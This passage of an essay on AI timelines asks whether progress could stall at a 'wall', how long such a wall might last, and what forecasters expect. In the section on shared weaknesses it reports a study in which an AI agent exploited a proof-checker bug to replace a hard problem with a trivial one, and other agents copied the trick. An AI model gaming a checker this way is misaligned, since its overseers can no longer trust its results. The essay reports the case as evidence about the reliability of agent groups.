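If we knew nothing about such claims except that the first three had failed, a standard rule of thumb due to Laplace would give the next one a chance of

(0 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 20%

The rule treats the claims as repeated trials of the same kind, but they rested on different arguments and put the wall at different levels. Also, every earlier warning will have been wrong whether progress stops in 2027 or never stops.

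The failed predictions are therefore better evidence of how well people can recognise a wall than of whether one exists. In all three cases, people took a real weakness or a disappointing model as a sign that the whole field was stopping. A similar argument today, based on one weak release or a list of embarrassing errors, deserves little weight. Gusev and Bernal Neira add that a limitation measured on one model is evidence only about that model on that date, while a measured ability remains relevant because later models build on it. They accept that the trend could still stop.

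The failed predictions of a wall are strong evidence against the view that neural networks lacked something they needed to get much beyond their 2022 level. A ceiling set by human data gave no reason to expect a wall in 2022 or 2024, when models were still well below experts in most fields, so the failures barely count against it. The evidence against that ceiling comes from fields where models have since passed expert level, above all mathematics.

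Forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Naam, who doubts that an intelligence explosion is coming, notes this record and admits he could be the next to make that mistake. The record is a reason to distrust confident predictions of a stall, but it comes from years when spending, computing power and the use of RL all grew very quickly, so it is weak evidence about progress once that growth slows.

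## How long a wall would last

If AI progress did stop near today's level, the wait for superintelligence would depend on how soon somebody found a way past the wall. Any estimate of that wait has to start from what makes a way past easier or harder to find.

### The yearly chance of getting past

The simplest model gives researchers the same chance of success every year. If h is the chance that somebody gets past the wall in a given year, then

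P(wall still stands after t years) = (1 − h)^t

| Yearly chance of getting past (h) | Still standing after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 8% | 0.6% | under 0.01% |
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 36% |

A wall has at least an even chance of lasting ten years only if h is below about 7%. The first section's example gave a near wall a 30% chance of lasting, which corresponds to an h of about 11% if "lasting" means ten years.

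Nobody knows h, the chance that the wall falls in a given year, and this uncertainty makes a long wall more likely than the average value of h suggests. Suppose h is equally likely to be 20% or 5%. The wall's chance of lasting ten years is 11% in the first case and 60% in the second, or about 35% overall. Most of that chance comes from the harder wall, and using the average h of 12.5% would understate it at 26%. If the wall were still there after five years, the chance that it was the harder kind would have risen from 50% to 70%, so the expected remaining wait would be longer than it was at the start.

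A ten-year wall might delay superintelligence by less than ten years, because hardware would probably keep improving in the meantime. At the 1.5-fold annual gain that Genewein and colleagues report, a dollar would buy about 58 times as much computing power after ten years. Whoever found the missing method could immediately use the extra computing power, which might make up some of the lost time unless progress soon hit another wall.

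### More researchers, and AI that helps them

The case for a high h starts with the resources available for the search. Companies now pay skilled AI researchers seven-figure salaries and a few leaders nine-figure ones, and private investors put hundreds of billions of dollars a year into the field. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that a shortage of data would delay developers only until someone invented a method that learns from less data, and that human learning proves such methods are possible.

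We can know that something is possible without knowing how long it will take. Physicists worked out in the 1930s that fusion powers the Sun, but no commercial power station runs on it yet. Extra researchers help only if they try different things. If ten research programmes each have an independent 3% chance of success in a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.97^10, or about 26%. If all ten need the same missing idea, the chance could be little more than 3%.

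Trammell (2026), head of economics at Epoch AI, explains in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* why doubling research effort may not double progress. A company that doubles everything in a factory can make twice as many goods, but two research teams may write the same paper. Trammell adds that some steps have to follow others. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because somebody has to find, install and test each improvement before the next round.

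AI systems at the wall could also help find a way past it. Even if sustaining Moore's law now takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s, Genewein and colleagues point out that a company could run about 20 times as many copies of an AI researcher within hours by taking chips from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. Training that many human researchers takes years. They consider it a strong assumption that hundreds of thousands of AI research assistants would have a negligible effect.

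Suppose h would be 10% with human researchers alone. If AI help doubled the pace of the whole search, each year would contain two years' worth of attempts, so h would rise to 19% and the chance of a ten-year wall would fall from 35% to 12%. If AI doubled the speed of only half the work, the pace would rise by a third and the chance of a ten-year wall would fall only to 25%. METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before makes some increase in h plausible. But that finding is about progress without a wall, and a wall would also stop AI assistants from getting better at choosing what to investigate, which is where they are weakest.

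### How much the success of reasoning models proves

The recent record suggests that a wall would not last long. The security researcher Carlini (2025) wrote *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* in March 2025, a few days before he joined Anthropic. In it he recalled that only six months earlier, people had been saying that language models were levelling off and nothing much better than GPT-4 would appear. Reasoning models had since proved them wrong.

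An obstacle is four times as likely to give way within a year if h is 20% as if h is 5%. Someone who thought the two values equally likely, and then saw an obstacle give way within a year, should put 80% on the higher value. The chance that the next wall lasts ten years then falls from 35% to about 21%. This assumes that the next obstacle is of the same kind. Carlini acknowledges that reinforcement learning may have been a one-off trick, or that each further trick may be harder to find than the last. The 2024 case is also weak evidence of how long a search takes, because the first reasoning model predated the reports of a plateau.

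A technology that stalls has got past every earlier obstacle, so the fact that AI developers have done the same is weaker evidence than it seems that they will get past the next one. Airliners got faster for decades until the 1960s, as engineers overcame each limit on their speed, but today's airliners fly no faster. How quickly AI developers got past earlier obstacles is still some evidence.

### Earlier stalls in AI

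AI research has stalled for long periods before. Carlini quotes Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, predicting in the 1970s that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average human within three to eight years. Neither the methods of that time nor the expert systems that followed, which applied rules that programmers wrote with the help of specialists, led to such a machine.

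The two AI winters, when funding and interest collapsed, ran from about 1974 to 1980 and from about 1987 to 1993. In the duration model, the average length of a wall is 1/h, so an average of six years implies an h of about 17% and a 16% chance that a wall lasts ten years. But the winters were gaps in funding rather than in ability, and the best chess programs kept improving through both.

Some technical obstacles lasted longer than either winter. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published a proof that the simplest neural networks can't learn certain basic patterns. Networks with more layers can, but a practical way to train them, called backpropagation, became widely known only in 1986, 17 years after the proof. Neural networks took over the field only after one called AlexNet won the ImageNet competition by a wide margin in 2012, 43 years after the proof. A new wall would have a 55% chance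 of lasting ten years if walls lasted 17 years on average, and a 79% chance if they lasted 43.

These cases aren't enough to determine h. There are very few of them, their dates are debatable, and people remember them because they were long. Much of the wait after 1986 was for faster computers and larger datasets, and a field that spends close to a trillion dollars a year on equipment is less likely to wait for those.

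*If Anyone Builds It* argues that past AI winters came when the governments funding the research lost patience with the lack of results, and that this pattern no longer applies because private investors now fund the research and the products earn money. This is a good reason to expect steadier funding, but it is less relevant to a wall caused by a missing idea. Backpropagation, for example, took as long as it did partly because few people were looking in the right place.

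### Experiments that take a fixed time

A wall would last longer if getting past it required physical experiments, as getting past the abstraction barrier might. Genewein and colleagues point out that machines can move heavy objects only so fast, and that living organisms and the weather are too complicated to simulate accurately for long. Faster computers therefore can't always replace experiments.

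In such a case, the assumption of a constant h is wrong. Suppose getting past a wall takes five two-year rounds of experiments, each of which depends on the results of the one before. Nobody can then get past it in less than ten years, however much they spend. More money can pay for more experiments in each round, but that only makes success at the end of the ten years more likely.

Experiments inside a data centre are usually much shorter. Even the largest training runs are unlikely to exceed about nine months, so five in a row would take less than four years, and most ideas need only small runs at first. Trammell also notes that better tools can shorten a series of steps. An accurate enough simulator of the robot factory would let engineers test many changes at once. Slow experiments are therefore a strong reason to expect a long wall only if the missing ability has to come from the physical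 world, as Yann LeCun and the abstraction barrier's proponents suspect.

### What a stall would do to investment

The money now available to search for a way past a wall depends on investors who expect progress. *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*, by Landymore, quotes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, who told The Guardian that "There is a clear possibility that we will hit a wall" and that researchers might not find a solution quickly. He thought this could cause a financial crash, because many of the people putting trillions of dollars into AI expect advances to continue at about the present pace. But he called a stall "a minority scenario" and thought continued progress more likely.

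Other details in the same article suggest how a crash could spread. David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia Capital wrote that only AGI would justify the investments proposed for the next decade. Some of the largest deals are also circular. Nvidia pledged to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which agreed to buy billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's chips. If investors lost confidence in either company, the other would suffer too.

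A fall in investment would lower h just when developers needed it to be high. Suppose h is 20% for the first two years of a wall. Investors then give up, and it drops to 5%. The chance that the wall lasts ten years is

0.8² × 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.42

The Moon programme shows how long a stall can last after funding falls. As Carlini recounts, NASA received 0.1% of the federal budget when it began in 1958. Its share grew tenfold in three years and another fourfold in the next four, and by 1969 it had landed people on the Moon. Its share then fell by half within about five years and never recovered, and nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972.

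Carlini points out that landing on the Moon made no money directly. AI companies, by contrast, already have paying customers, and today's systems would stay useful if progress stalled. The analyst Benedict Evans told The Guardian that people don't have to believe in AGI to think generative AI is important, and he compared AI spending with the oil and gas industry's, which is about $600 billion a year. But AI capital spending is now approaching $1 trillion a year, so his comparison no longer makes it look ordinary.

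Revenue might also pay for less research than it does now. If the best models stopped improving, competitors would catch up with them. Genewein and colleagues expect today's cognitive work to become a commodity that customers can buy from interchangeable suppliers. Companies that sell a commodity usually earn thin margins, so they have little to spend on speculative research. A crash would probably reduce research a great deal without ending it. Researchers outside the big companies might benefit from cheap second-hand chips.

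### Whether many capped systems could add up to superintelligence

Even if no single model improved, a very large group of models might still be superintelligent, as Genewein and colleagues argue.

Their argument begins with computing costs, which they cautiously estimate are falling at least fourfold a year. At that rate, the same budget would run about a million (4^10) times as many copies after ten years. They call the result "cognitive industrialization". Almost anyone, they argue, could then spend a few dollars on runs like those that produced the forced Navier–Stokes proof, rewrote a 500,000-line program in another language in under two weeks, and found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. Since 2023, the prices customers pay for a given benchmark score have fallen even faster, by a factor of 5 to 13 a year, though price competition accounts for part of that.

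They also describe why a group of AI agents might be more capable than its members. The agents could divide a problem among specialists, as a research institute does, and share what they learned almost instantly. An AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee, so the organisation would need fewer layers of management.

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (October 2026), Naam makes the opposing case. He accepts that more agents solve many problems faster, but finds that they add much less to a group's ability to solve harder problems. His argument depends on how quickly the returns diminish. If output grows in proportion to the number of agents raised to the power of 0.5, doubling it takes four times as many agents. At a power of 0.2 it takes 32 times as many, and at 0.1, 1,024 times as many.

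The table applies these powers to ten years of falling costs on a fixed budget. The last column covers the case where a shortage of ideas has also stopped algorithms from getting more efficient, so only hardware improves.

| Returns to extra agents | Gain in output from about a million times as many | Gain from 58 times as many |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 1,048,576-fold | 58-fold |
| Power of 0.5 | 1,024-fold | 7.6-fold |
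| Power of 0.2 | 16-fold | 2.3-fold |
| Power of 0.1 | 4-fold | 1.5-fold |

Naam thinks the best evidence on larger teams points to returns even weaker than these. With logarithmic returns, each tenfold increase in agents adds the same number of points to a score. At five points per tenfold increase, a million times as many agents would add 30 points, and some results flatten faster. By contrast, he writes, Alan Chan and colleagues assume in their model that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. He is also unimpressed by the ten thousand agents behind the Navier–Stokes proof, because their number doesn't show how much each one contributed. He wants more data and expects to revise his view as it comes in.

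Naam's argument is strong against the idea that numbers alone could produce repeated conceptual breakthroughs. It is weaker against superintelligence as Genewein and colleagues define it, because they compare AI with large groups of human experts, which also have diminishing returns. Ten thousand physicists aren't ten thousand times as likely as one to have the crucial idea. To meet this standard, a group of AI systems would only have to use its members better than human groups do. Working faster would also help.

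The members' own abilities are a bigger difficulty. Genewein and colleagues assume that each agent is already an AGI, but a wall at the present level would leave every model weak in the same places. A million models might all be excellent at mathematics, for example, but poor at choosing research directions. People could direct them, and together they might accomplish an enormous amount, but the work would go no faster than those people could choose good problems and judge the results.

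Shared weaknesses can also make a group less reliable. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, because the hundred would have had the same biases. Genewein and colleagues describe a case study by Paglieri and colleagues in which AI agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Several other agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott, but they could not stop the cheating.

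Groups of AI agents may improve even if the individual models don't. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* reports that OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents, giving them tools to send messages and encouraging them to pursue goals together. OpenAI's Noam Brown, who has worked on this, called such cooperation very difficult to train. If developers have only begun to train cooperation, results from today's teams understate what the same models could do later.

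Trammell calls the tools for dividing, coordinating and recombining work "parallelization technology". If it improves at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, extra researchers stay as useful as the standard models assume. If it improves more slowly, progress can still accelerate but takes longer to do so. If it improves too slowly, progress speeds up but doesn't keep accelerating. He says hardly anyone has studied which of these is true. One test would be to give larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for the same length of time and see when additional agents mostly repeat one another's work.

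### What forecasters expect

Forecasts of when AGI or superintelligence will arrive differ by decades, partly because they use different definitions.

| Forecast | What it predicts | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | The first general AI system | October 2032 |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | Superintelligence | July 2034 |
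| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, April–May 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, April–May 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |

About 1,900 people on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, predicted when the first general AI system would arrive. To qualify, the system must also be able to assemble a model car, which takes some physical skill. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets a much higher standard for intellectual work, requiring AI to be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. Its superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions.

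The institute's panel gave an 80% chance that most of its members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Combined with the experts' median of 2050, this implies roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), leaving about 60% for AGI arriving later or not arriving this century. But the institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

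A forecaster can give a late date without expecting a wall. One person might predict AGI in 2045 because they expect slow, steady progress, and another because they expect progress to stop in 2027, resume in 2040 and then go quickly. A forecast can also move later without anyone predicting a wall, as the AI Futures Project's did. Its scenario *AI 2027* had described superintelligence arriving within a few years. According to 一色 (Isshiki), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, the project's December 2025 model moved its dates about four years later. The model allowed for power shortages, delays in building data centres and limited chip supply, which slow progress. It put fully automated coding in May 2031 and superintelligence about three years after that.

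Such revisions can also reverse direction quickly. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam says recent updates from the project's leaders again point to a fairly early takeoff, but he disputes that forecast. He finds that between June and October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete with 80% success grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. Because the length still grew, his evidence is another argument for a slowdown rather than a stall.

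These dates limit how much probability forecasters can give to a long wall near today's level. If people on Metaculus give a general AI system a 50% chance of arriving by October 2032, they can give at most a 50% chance to a ten-year wall that would prevent it. The institute's figures allow at most about 60% for all causes of a delay past 2050 combined, including slow progress, deliberate pauses and walls further up. The dates don't set a minimum, so a forecaster who holds any of them could think a long wall near today's level has almost no chance.

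We would learn more by asking what models will be able to do a few years from now. In 2025 Carlini wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if models were better than human experts at most economically useful cognitive tasks within three to five years, or if after five years they had improved only in ordinary ways, mainly by getting cheaper and somewhat better. He thought neither extreme likely. He advised anyone who believes in a fundamental limit to write down in advance what a model would have to do to prove them wrong.
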